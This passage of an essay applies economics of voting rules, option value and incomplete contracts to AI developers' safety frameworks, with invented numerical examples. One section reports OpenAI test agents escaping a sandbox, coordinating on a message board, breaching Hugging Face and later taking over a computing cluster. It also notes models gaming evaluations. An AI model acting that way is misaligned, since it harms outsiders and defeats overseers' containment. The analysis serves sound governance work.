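A carefully chosen quota does little good if the committee can easily replace it. Barberà and Jackson call a quota self-stable if no alternative would win enough votes under that quota to replace it. Simple majority is self-stable if all members are equally likely to favour future changes, but it may not be if some are more likely to favour them than others.

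One of their examples has ten voters. Six expect to favour almost every change and want a quota of four, while the other four expect to oppose almost every change and want a quota of eight. In an AI company, these might be six managers focused on growth and four focused on safety. With a quota of five or six, the growth managers have enough votes to lower it to four. But with a quota of four, the safety managers have enough votes to raise it to eight. Only quotas of seven and eight are stable. In another example, with five voters of three kinds, no quota is stable.

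Requiring a larger majority to change the voting rule than to make ordinary decisions can solve the problem. A committee that makes ordinary decisions by simple majority but needs unanimity to change that rule will always keep both rules. California had the opposite arrangement until 2000, when school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement. A ballot measure that year lowered the requirement to 55 per cent and passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote.

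An AI developer would make the same mistake if it required eight votes to loosen a safeguard but let five members change that requirement. In the company with six managers focused on growth and four focused on safety, even a quota of six would last if changing the quota took seven votes.

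## The value of waiting for evidence against the value of deciding in advance

Even a committee with a sensible quota has to choose when to vote. If it commits the developer to strict safeguards a year before a launch, it is partly guessing. If it waits, it will know more, but by then somebody may have taken an irreversible step.

### A road through a forest

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Claude Henry studied this choice through a plan for a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road later, but once they build it, they cannot get the forest back if they learn that it was worth more. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages take the irreversible step too often, even if they do not mind risk. Arrow and Fisher reached the same conclusion about developing wild land in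 *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

Economists call the extra worth of keeping such a choice open its option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it as a formula. Let *B*₀ be the later benefit from land that is still wild and *B*₁ the later benefit from developed land, both uncertain today. Then

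option value = E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁]),

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. A planner who learns the benefits before choosing always gets the larger one, while a planner who chooses today can only pick the larger average. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if waiting teaches nothing. Fisher concedes that going by averages may seem irrational, but says that generations of cost-benefit analysts have done it, himself included.

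Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI developer can publish a model's weights now or in a year, and that there is a 30 per cent chance the model is dangerous. Publishing now would bring a benefit of 5 in the first year. After that, published weights would bring a benefit of 40 if the model is harmless and cause a loss of 60 if it is dangerous. Their average later value is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10, so a developer that goes by averages publishes now and expects 15 in total. If it waits and learns whether the model is dangerous, it publishes only a harmless one and expects 0.7 × 40 = 28.

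The option value is 28 − 10 = 18. Waiting also gives up the first year's 5, so its net advantage is 13. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that economists have used "option value" for both the value of learning (here 18) and the net value of holding back (here 13).

This argument favours delaying publication of the weights, because publication is irreversible. It does not justify a developer publishing them and putting off its decision about safeguards.

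### Irreversible steps on both sides

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall those copies by making a commitment later. The same is true if the weights are stolen. Deaths caused by a catastrophe are also irreversible.

Caution can also have irreversible effects. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy may be impossible to recover, as when money goes into equipment with only one use. A developer that builds a heavily guarded data centre for a model that turns out to be harmless cannot get most of the money back. If it delays a launch, customers and engineers may leave for a rival and stay there.

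The losses from caution are usually smaller and easier to limit than the losses from too little caution. A developer can still launch after a delay, but it cannot recall a stolen file. Losing a lead to a competitor is the hardest case because the loss may be permanent, and if the new leader is less careful, the public is also worse off.

Governments face the same choice. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

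### When waiting pays

Suppose strict safeguards mean a loss of 20 units for the developer, and a model has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous enough to need them. If the model is dangerous and the developer goes without them, the loss is 100. A developer that always uses strict safeguards loses 20, and one that never uses them loses 30 on average. If the developer can wait and learn whether the model is dangerous before any harm occurs, it can use safeguards only when they are needed, and its average loss falls to 0.3 × 20 = 6.

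The developer may fail to tighten its safeguards when the evidence calls for it, for instance because of commercial pressure just before a launch. If that happens with probability *t*, waiting costs

0.3 × [20(1 − *t*) + 100*t*] = 6 + 24*t*.

This is less than 20 when *t* is below 14/24, or 58 per cent, so even a developer that ignored half the warnings would do better to wait than to be strict every time.

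If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the expected loss from waiting is 6 + 294*t*, and waiting is better than deciding in advance only if *t* is below 5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its *t* is that low, a developer would need to make about 59 such decisions in a row without a failure, and no developer has faced that many.

More generally, let *q* be the chance that the model needs the safeguards, *c* their cost and *H* the harm. As long as being always strict costs less than never being strict, waiting is the better policy if

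*t* < *c*(1 − *q*)/[*q*(*H* − *c*)].

Waiting is more attractive when the danger is rarer. If only 3 per cent of models need the safeguards and the harm is 1,000, waiting is the better choice as long as *t* is below 66 per cent. People who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be may still disagree about waiting because they disagree about how likely one is.

### Evidence that comes late or is wrong

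Evidence doesn't help if it arrives after the harm or if the developer ignores it. Tests can also be wrong, either passing a dangerous model or raising an alarm about a harmless one. The table gives the expected loss from waiting when these problems occur separately and together. A developer that is always strict loses 20 in every case.

| What goes wrong | Cost of waiting, harm of 100 | Cost of waiting, harm of 1,000 |
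|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| The developer fails to tighten one time in ten | 8.4 | 35.4 |
| The evidence comes too late one time in five | 10.8 | 64.8 |
| Tests pass a fifth of dangerous models and raise alarms about a fifth of harmless ones | 13.6 | 67.6 |
| All of these | 18.2 | 132.7 |

If the harm is 100, waiting is still slightly better than deciding in advance even when all of these problems occur together, but if the harm is 1,000, any one of them makes waiting the worse choice.

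Waiting for the test results has no option value, because the tests miss so many dangerous models that a sensible developer would keep the safeguards whatever the results. A model that passes still has about a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the harm is 1,000, the average loss is 97 if the developer drops the safeguards after a pass and 20 if it keeps them. A pass would justify dropping the safeguards only if the tests missed fewer than 4 per cent of dangerous models.

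Developers may struggle to reach that accuracy. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. They also report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

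### Why faster learning can call for more caution now

Expecting better evidence soon can be a reason to wait, but it can also be a reason to do more today. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare two strategies, "learn then act" and "act then learn", for a good that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on total consumption, so consumption today adds to the danger later. The nearest parallel in AI is a hazard that accumulates, such as copies of a model's weights in circulation.

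Better information has two opposite effects on current consumption in the model. People will be able to adjust to what they learn, which makes them better off on average, so they worry less and consume more now. But their later exposure to the risk will also depend heavily on what they learn, which makes the future look riskier, and prudent people respond by consuming less now.

The prospect of better information justifies more caution now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. If *v* measures how much people value an outcome, risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″. For a common family of preferences, with relative risk aversion *γ* and consumption *c*, these equal *γ*/*c* and (*γ* + 1)/*c*, so the condition becomes *γ* < 1. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of *γ* from 0.1 to 100, so it is unclear whether the prospect of better information justifies more caution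 or less.

In the numerical example with *γ* at 0.5, better information cuts early consumption from 10 to 4. If people also cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays, early consumption falls below 2. With *γ* at 2 and no such limit, better information raises early consumption.

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) had given a more general test. If the value of a little more early action is a convex function of what the decision-maker later believes, better information calls for more early action, and less if the function is concave. In one example, a firm buys equipment before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price makes the firm buy less equipment if workers can easily replace it, and more otherwise.

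An AI developer builds secure facilities long before a launch but can hire people to monitor its models later. If extra staff can make up for weak facilities, the developer has reason to build less now and wait for test results. If they can't, the prospect of further evidence may be a reason to build more now.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think economists have overstated the importance of exceptions to the ordinary case for flexibility. They argue that the conditions Gollier and colleagues propose are sufficient but not necessary, so the case can hold even where those conditions fail. In their simulations of a saver, the exception came from a strong wish to keep consumption even over time, not from dislike of risk. A developer that simply adds up its gains and losses, as in the waiting example, can therefore still use the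 ordinary argument, but it has to work out which of its choices keeps more options open.

Gollier and colleagues end with a different reason for precaution, that it may protect society from opportunistic decision-makers it cannot monitor well. In the waiting example, this is the concern that *t* is high. But Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that while interested parties may exploit a lack of evidence, others may also invoke precaution for demagogy or protectionism.

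### Starting strict and relaxing later

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined two irreversible mistakes that a society could make while it expects to learn more about pollution. It may want to emit less now, in case the damage is permanent, but it may also want to spend less on pollution control, in case the equipment proves useless.

The same conflict arises when a developer starts with strict safeguards and drops them if the model turns out not to need them. Let *s* be the share of the safeguards' cost that it cannot recover. With the earlier figures, starting strict costs

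20 × (0.3 + 0.7*s*) = 6 + 14*s*,

assuming that the evidence is right and the developer keeps the safeguards when the model needs them. Waiting costs 6 + 24*t*, so starting strict is better whenever *t* is more than 0.58*s*. If the harm is 1,000, it is better whenever *t* is more than a twenty-first of *s*.

Almost none of the cost of a guarded data centre can be recovered (*s* is close to 1), but limits on who may use a model can be lifted in a day. If a fifth of the cost of access limits cannot be recovered, starting strict costs 8.8. This is better than waiting if the developer would fail to tighten more than 12 per cent of the time, or more than 1 per cent if the harm is 1,000. Developers therefore have less reason to wait before imposing access limits than before spending heavily on buildings.

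Studies of climate policy find the same conflict. *Option values and the timing of climate policy*, a 2003 working paper, concludes that irreversible warming makes early action more valuable, while irreversible spending on cleaner technology makes it less valuable. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, find no simple answer when uncertainty about the environment is small, but recommend cutting emissions at once when it is large enough.

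### What a commitment gives that waiting cannot

A developer that waits may learn what it needs too late to build it. Suppose the harm of 100 would build up evenly over the year after release, and the developer needs *d* months to put the safeguards in place once it learns of the danger. If it learns on the day of release, waiting costs

0.3 × (20 + 100*d*/12) = 6 + 2.5*d*,

which exceeds 20 once *d* is more than 5.6 months. With a harm of 1,000, the limit is about 17 days. The developer could hold the model back while it builds, but then it bears the cost of the delay. If it commits itself a year ahead, it can do much of the work before the evidence arrives.

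Faster AI progress makes the head start from deciding in advance more valuable, because it does not speed up human decision-making to the same degree. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares rapid technical progress to a slowing of human thought and institutions. The essay quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who believed that the American government would have taken a much riskier course during the Cuban missile crisis if it had only 24 hours to decide. Developers may likewise choose worse safeguards in the last weeks before a launch than they would with months to prepare.

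Other people also plan around a commitment. Engineers, rivals and legislators who act on it may not recover what they give up if the developer changes its mind. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that investment is especially sensitive to risk when the investor cannot get the money back. Governments that want more investment therefore need stable and credible policies.

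Suppose a security company must spend 12 to make tools for a developer's safeguards. It will earn 5 at the end of each of the next four years if the developer's safety commitment is still in force. If the chance that the developer drops the commitment is 10 per cent each year, the company expects to earn 15.5, so it makes the tools. If the chance is 30 per cent, it expects to earn 8.9, so it does not. It might also wait to see whether the commitment lasts. A developer that stays free to change its plans gives everyone who depends on it a reason to do the same, and may find that nobody has made the tools when it needs them.

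Reliance also has a drawback. When more people plan around a commitment, more of them lose out when the developer corrects a mistake in it.

### Commitments that expire

A developer could compromise by making a commitment that expires after a fixed term unless the developer renews it. Other people could rely on it until a known date, and a mistaken commitment would bind the developer only until then. When deciding whether to renew, the developer would have better evidence than it had at the start.

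When the term ends, though, the developer is in the same position as in the waiting example. If it has probability *t* of failing to renew a safeguard that is needed, the expected cost of the next term is 6 + 24*t*. If the commitment instead continues until the developer lifts it, and the developer has probability *r* of failing to lift a safeguard that is unnecessary, the expected cost is 6 + 14*r*, assuming the whole cost of 20 falls in that term. Automatic expiry is therefore better only if *t* is below 0.58*r*. If the harm were 1,000, *t* would have to be below *r*/21.

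A commitment that expires automatically will lapse if the committee that should renew it is deadlocked or distracted. Automatic expiry therefore suits commitments whose loss would do little damage, such as a duty to run one particular test, but it is dangerous for safeguards against a catastrophe.

An expiry date can undo the protection that a voting threshold provides. Suppose a ten-member committee needs seven votes to loosen a commitment. If renewal also takes seven votes, four members can end a safeguard by refusing to renew it. To keep the original protection, the developer would have to let any four members renew the safeguard. The expiry date would then mainly force the committee to look at the evidence and vote, which may be reason enough to have one.

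The best length for a term depends on how quickly the commitment goes out of date and how much each renewal costs. Let *R* be the cost of a renewal, including the risk that a necessary safeguard lapses, and suppose that the monthly cost of an outdated commitment rises by *g* each month. Over a term of *T* months, the average monthly cost is *R*/*T* + *gT*/2, which is lowest at

*T* = √(2*R*/*g*).

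With *R* at 18 and *g* at 1, the best term is six months. If commitments go out of date four times as fast, it falls to three months. But if more dangerous models also make a lapse four times as harmful, six months is still best.

Six months may be too short for people who have to invest. The security company would recover its investment of 12 if the developer guaranteed the commitment for three years, but not if it guaranteed only two. Three years is a very long time at the present pace of AI, so a developer could set different terms for different safeguards. The physical security of its data centres could have a long term, because it takes years to build and protects one model after another, while the access limits on a single model could have a short one. The developer could also hold each renewal vote several months before the commitment expires, so that people who rely on it have notice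 and the vote is less likely to fall in the last weeks before a launch.

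## Events that no commitment foresaw

A developer that renews its commitments every few months can correct outdated terms, but renewal doesn't help with a danger that no term describes. Few contracts in force in early 2020 had a clause about a pandemic, and the people who wrote safety frameworks in 2023 were even less able to predict the events of 2026.

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every situation. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, explain that it is often impractical to specify every relevant event. The parties may also be unable to describe an event in enough detail for a court to verify later that it happened.

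### Who decides in the gaps

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that if a contract can't cover everything, it matters a great deal who decides in the cases it leaves out. In their theory, the owner of the asset involved makes those decisions. Hart and John Moore developed the idea further in 1990.

Who gets to decide matters that an agreement leaves open affects what other people do beforehand. Suppose an outside laboratory could spend 6 to prepare a new safety test and would earn 10 from the results. Its agreement with an AI developer doesn't cover access to the kind of model the laboratory wants to test. Once the laboratory has spent the money, the developer can demand half of the 10 as the price of access. The laboratory would then get 5 and lose 1 overall, so it doesn't prepare the test. If the agreement let the laboratory decide which models to test, the laboratory would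 gain 4.

When something happens that a developer's own safety framework doesn't cover, the developer decides what to do. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it remains free to pause development, or take similar measures, even where the policy doesn't require them. This discretion lets a company be more careful than its policy requires, but also lets it go ahead with something dangerous that the policy doesn't mention. Later that month, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The trustees may now learn more about situations the policy doesn't cover, but the company still decides how to respond to them.

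Who decides unforeseen cases also affects how hard people try to anticipate them. In *Satisficing Contracts*, Bolton and Faure-Grimaud model parties for whom deliberation takes time. These parties may leave a matter open and agree only on who will decide it, and whoever gets that right can put off thinking about it. A developer that decides every case its framework omits has little reason to look for such cases early, and would have more reason to list them if an outsider made those decisions.

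### Foreseeing the harm without the event

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argues that, under certain conditions, a contract can deal with an event without naming it. People who can't foresee events may still be able to estimate how much they could gain or lose. They can write the contract in terms of those gains and losses and fill in the physical details later.

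In a simple example, a buyer will need a particular good, worth *v* to her, but neither she nor the seller can yet say what it will be. They agree that the seller will name a good when the time comes, and the buyer will either accept it and pay *v* or reject it and pay nothing. This gives the seller an incentive to offer the right good. In the general version, one party announces which actions are possible and what each would be worth to both sides. The other party can challenge the announcement, and a false announcement or a false challenge leads to a fine. Since both parties know the facts by then, neither gains by lying.

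An AI developer could similarly promise to keep the expected harm to outsiders below a stated amount, whatever the activity, and to name a suitable safeguard whenever a new danger appeared. Nobody would have to know in advance where the danger would come from. An outside challenger could dispute the developer's choice of safeguard before an arbitrator.

The theorem depends on several conditions that AI developers may not meet. The parties must be able to put probabilities on their future gains and losses, but forecasts of catastrophic harm are little better than guesses. Both parties must also learn the facts afterwards, though outsiders seldom know as much about a model as its developer.

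The theorem can also fail when the contract has to reward effort. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widgets come out blue if he worked hard and red if he didn't, although nobody cares about the colour. A contract that mentions colour can reward effort. If nobody thought of colour beforehand, the parties can't use it later, because by then it doesn't affect what either of them wants. Similarly, a promise to reward careful safety testing may have to name in advance the records that would show whether staff took care.

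The longest dispute has been about renegotiation. The fines deter lying only if people expect to pay them, but after a lie both parties might prefer a new deal to a wasteful punishment. Ilya Segal, and Hart and Moore in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), studied trades in which only one of many possible goods turns out to be the right one. When there are many possible goods and the parties can renegotiate, the best contract may achieve little more than no contract.

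Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could register their contract publicly and promise a large payment to whichever of them reported a secret second deal. They also show that the objection is much weaker if the parties dislike risk. A fine of random size can then hurt the payer without benefiting the recipient, so neither side gains by provoking a false accusation.

Renegotiation is a much bigger problem for a safety framework than for a contract, because the developer can amend the text without anyone else's agreement. Maskin and Tirole's remedy would require someone outside the company who knew the facts, stood to benefit from making a sound challenge, and could hold the developer to its original promise.

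Maskin and Tirole accept that the difficulty of foreseeing and describing events matters in practice. They object that economists had modelled people who could calculate every future payoff but couldn't write a long contract, and they call for a theory of people with limited powers of reasoning. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) moves toward such a theory with a model in which thinking about possible events takes effort. People who write safety frameworks have little time and face unfamiliar technology, so this model probably fits them better than the theorem does.

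### Two defects in a text

If describing duties and circumstances takes effort, a developer has to choose what to leave out. *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) distinguishes discretion from rigidity. A contract has discretion if it doesn't specify the parties' duties in enough detail, and rigidity if it specifies them but doesn't vary them enough with circumstances. A rigid term in this sense can still be easy to amend, so "unconditional" is a clearer word for it here.

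A calculation with invented figures shows when each defect is worth accepting. A safeguard costs 20, and leaving it out of a model that needs it causes a harm of 100. Without a commitment, the developer would leave it out in half the cases where it is needed. Describing the safeguard in the framework costs 2, and describing the circumstances that call for it costs another 5. The table gives the expected loss beyond what a perfectly careful and well-informed developer would bear.

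| Chance that the model needs the safeguard | No term | Unconditional term | Term with a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.2 | 21.4 | 7 |
| 30% | 12 | 16 | 7 |
| 90% | 36 | 4 | 7 |

A condition for when to apply a safeguard is most worth writing when the need for the safeguard is hardest to predict. The developer does best to write nothing if the need is rare, and should apply the safeguard every time if the need is almost certain, since it then doesn't have to describe exceptions.

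If the circumstances are so unfamiliar that the burden of describing them rises from 5 to 15, a condition is never the best choice. The developer should then leave the safeguard out of its framework if the chance of needing it is below about 37 per cent, and require it unconditionally otherwise. If the harm is 1,000, leaving the safeguard out is best only below about 3.5 per cent. Between 3.5 and 25 per cent, a condition is best despite the greater burden, and above 25 per cent the developer should always apply the safeguard. When a catastrophe is possible, a developer should therefore accept many terms that are sometimes needlessly strict rather than leave a gap.

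A developer could also write a plain term and replace it whenever circumstances change. *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) compares this approach with writing a conditional clause once. In its example, an airport guard should search a passenger's bag only if it is red. The employer can put that condition in the contract or issue a new instruction for each passenger. In a more uncertain setting, the instruction changes more often, which favors the conditional clause. With the figures above, the clause costs an extra 5 once and each new instruction costs 2, so the clause is cheaper if the developer expects three or more changes.

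Fast AI progress makes circumstances change more often, which favours conditional commitments, but it also makes future circumstances harder to describe. Battigalli and Maggi find that in intermediate cases parties should start with a plain clause and add the condition later, citing American natural gas contracts that gained conditions over the years. Anthropic's policy changed similarly. In March 2025 the company split its AI research thresholds into two levels and added a threshold for help with state weapons programmes.

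The parties in this model always see what has happened before they write the next instruction, but an AI developer may learn about a new circumstance only from the damage it causes.

### Four lapses under Anthropic's first policy

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four ways it had not met the policy's literal requirements, each with a different cause.

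Anthropic finished the evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, although it said that the definition of the interval was ambiguous. The deadline made no allowance for testers who needed a few more days to bring out everything a model could do. If Anthropic had been unable to change the text, its staff would have had to keep choosing between rushed tests and late ones. But the company could have solved this by allowing a short extension whenever it published a reason, instead of doubling the interval.

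Anthropic had also promised that its tests would leave a sixfold safety buffer, so that they would give a warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. In one area of risk, staff had not designed the tests to establish that buffer and couldn't predict it with confidence using the company's methods, so they relied on observation and rough predictions.

Here the policy was wrong because it assumed a method of measurement that didn't exist. If nobody could have changed it, Anthropic would have had to stop scaling until it had such a method or remain in breach. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It revised the policy to acknowledge the problem. A stricter revision would have required a larger, rough margin until tests could measure the buffer, and the full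 buffer as soon as they could.

Anthropic's policy named a set of placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work on its own, but it was ambiguous about whether the company had to amend the policy before replacing them. Anthropic replaced them with tasks that it believed better tested the same standard, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours. If an amendment had required a large majority, staff would have had to use the weaker tasks in the meantime or choose the reading that avoided a vote.

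Some tests also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic didn't blame the policy's wording for this. Making the policy harder to change would have made no difference, because staff had not fully carried it out.

Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. Its account supports both conclusions, but the company wrote the terms, interpreted them, judged that every lapse posed minimal risk, and then rewrote the terms. Readers have to rely on the company's own claim that the replacement tasks were better.

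### The break-in at Hugging Face

The lapses at Anthropic did no known harm. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of a test that measured how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the models were supposed to work without internet access. Agents that were stuck found a way onto the internet, exchanged discoveries on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for answers. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers, where they took credentials and a limited amount of private data. None of this improved their scores. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed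 it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it wanted to measure the models' full abilities, which safeguards against hacking would have hidden. The agents responsible for most of the break-in ran on a research model that the company never intended to release.

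OpenAI's framework at the time required security during a dangerous model's development but tied its other safeguards to release or wide use inside the company. A test of an unreleased research model doesn't clearly count as either, so it was unclear at best whether the framework covered the danger that a model might attack outsiders during a test. Like other if-then commitments, the framework could work only if the developer found out what a model was able to do before the model did any damage, an assumption that turned out to be wrong.

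Making that framework harder to amend would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI could have run the same test without amending it. Requiring every director to approve each change might also have delayed any new term on testing, although OpenAI could still have adopted the practice without amending the framework.

A rule that customer safeguards must always be on would probably have helped. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. But the rule would also have made dangerous models look harmless in such tests, which OpenAI relies on to decide what safeguards a model needs.

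A conditional term could have avoided much of this conflict by letting testers switch off the models' refusals only while someone monitored the agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight. The company now requires monitoring in such tests.

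The framework did not cover this event, but the event was foreseeable. OpenAI might have written such a term in time if the right people had known what their colleagues had seen. An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it didn't know about the board or understand its significance, and the tests resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

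A promise in Maskin and Tirole's style, that no OpenAI model would damage an outsider's systems, would have made the break-in a clear breach even if no one had foreseen how it would happen. It would also have given OpenAI a stronger reason to look for such dangers. But Maskin and Tirole's theorem assumes that the parties know the facts when they fill in the details, and OpenAI's leaders didn't know them during the attack.

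OpenAI also controlled part of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the warnings in May or the agents' later takeover of one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

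### How much harm the text covers

Let *v* be the share of expected harm that would arise in ways the framework describes, and *m* the chance that the developer keeps its commitments when they become costly. If the commitments prevent the harm they describe whenever the developer keeps them, and the developer takes no other precautions, the share of harm that remains is

1 − *vm*.

Suppose the framework covers 60 per cent of the harm and the developer keeps its commitments half the time. This prevents 30 per cent of the harm and leaves 70 per cent. If the commitments were harder to abandon and the developer kept them 90 per cent of the time, 46 per cent would remain. Even if the developer always kept them, 40 per cent would remain. But if the developer kept them 90 per cent of the time and also extended the framework to cover 80 per cent of the harm, only 28 per cent would remain.

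Raising *m* by one percentage point reduces the remaining harm by *v* percentage points, and raising *v* by the same amount reduces it by *m*, so raising whichever is lower helps more. A developer that already keeps its promises reliably gains more by describing new dangers, while one that often abandons a thorough framework gains more by making its commitments harder to abandon.

New AI abilities reduce *v*, the share of harm that the commitments would prevent if kept, unless somebody adds terms to cover them. If *v* falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while the text stays the same, a developer that keeps every commitment still fails to prevent 70 per cent of the harm. This is the same share as for the developer that kept its commitments only half the time when *v* was 0.6.

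## Precise rules or general standards for capability thresholds

A developer that extends its framework to a new danger must decide how precisely to define the ability that triggers its safeguards. It can fix a number in advance, or it can set the threshold where a model would "significantly help" an attacker and work out what that means when a model arrives. Legislators have the same choice with speeding. They can ban driving above 100 kilometres an hour, or they can ban driving too fast for the conditions and let the courts decide how fast that is.

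Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules and standards differ in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas people subject to a standard must judge for themselves when they act, and a court decides afterwards. A rule therefore usually takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work to interpret and apply. Because a rule is written once but saves work each time someone applies it, the extra effort is worthwhile when the same question comes up often.

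Kaplow also expected people to follow rules more closely than standards, because it is easier to find out what a rule requires. An engineer designing security for next year's model can plan around a numerical threshold, but can only guess how managers will interpret "significantly".

He distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A speed limit can be a single number or a long table of roads and weather conditions, and lawmakers fix both in advance. The single number is easier to write and apply, but it penalizes some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones. A threshold can also contain a number and still leave most of its content to be decided later. To apply "doubles the rate of AI progress", for example, somebody has to decide afterwards what the rate was and what it would have been otherwise.

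### How long a rule has to last

Suppose a precise threshold costs 12 units to write and 0.25 each time somebody applies it, while a general one costs 2 to write and 1 to apply. After *n* uses, the rule has cost 12 + 0.25*n* and the standard 2 + *n*. The two are equal at

*n* = (12 − 2)/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 13.

If the developer applies the threshold ten times a year, the rule has to stay valid for 16 months before it pays for itself.

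At METR's published rates, the length of tasks that models can handle grows between 5.6-fold and 44-fold in 16 months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, and none of the first eight lasted more than 13 months. A new version may leave some thresholds unchanged, but a developer that writes a precise threshold today can't count on keeping it for 16 months.

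Fast progress doesn't automatically favour standards, however, because developers with more models to assess also apply their thresholds more often. The rule is worthwhile if its uses per year multiplied by its life in years exceed 13. If models come out twice as often and rules go out of date twice as fast, that product stays the same, and the choice between a rule and a standard depends more on other assumptions.

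| Assumption changed | Uses before the rule pays | Months it must last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 16 |
| The rule's wrong answers cost 0.25 per use on average | 20 | 24 |
| Outsiders also apply the threshold, 40 times a year | 13 | 3 |
| The developer already has a rule and can update it for 3 units | 4 | 5 |

The third row assumes that regulators, customers and journalists also want to know whether a model has crossed the threshold. A rule saves them work too, so it makes up for the work of writing it within about three months. But the developer doesn't do their work, and if it counts only its own ten uses, it will think this takes 16 months. It may therefore choose a standard when a rule would take less work in total.

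In the last row, the benefit of each update only has to match the 3 units it takes to make. This favors making precise thresholds easy to revise, although a developer can also use easy revisions to escape them.

### From counting operations to judging arguments

The thresholds in use range from a number that anyone with the records can check to a test with no fixed content.

| Threshold | Who applies it | What decides it |
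|---|---|---|
| Training-compute limits in law | The developer, subject to checks by a regulator | The number of operations used in training |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold | Anthropic | An estimate of how far AI has sped up its own development |
| Google DeepMind's AI research threshold | Google DeepMind | A judgement that AI progress has accelerated substantially |
| The "strong argument" test | Anthropic for now, ideally an outside body | Any evidence that makes a convincing case for safety |

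The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. Counting operations takes little judgement, but it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example in which training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations by using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after.

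A compute limit can become looser without any change to its text. It also covers more harmless models as training budgets grow. The European Commission can respond by changing the figure or by designating a model that falls below it. The second option adds a standard to the rule.

### Five wordings in 21 months

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more ambitious than a compute limit because it describes what a model can do. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, summarises the October 2024 wording in its entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic has changed the wording repeatedly since then.

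| Version of | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerating "effective scaling" (growth in computing power and efficiency combined) |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds with their own safeguards |
| February 2026 | Compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
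| April 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress expected without significant help from AI |
| July 2026 | The same, except that the rate must also be double the fastest sustained pace seen without such help |

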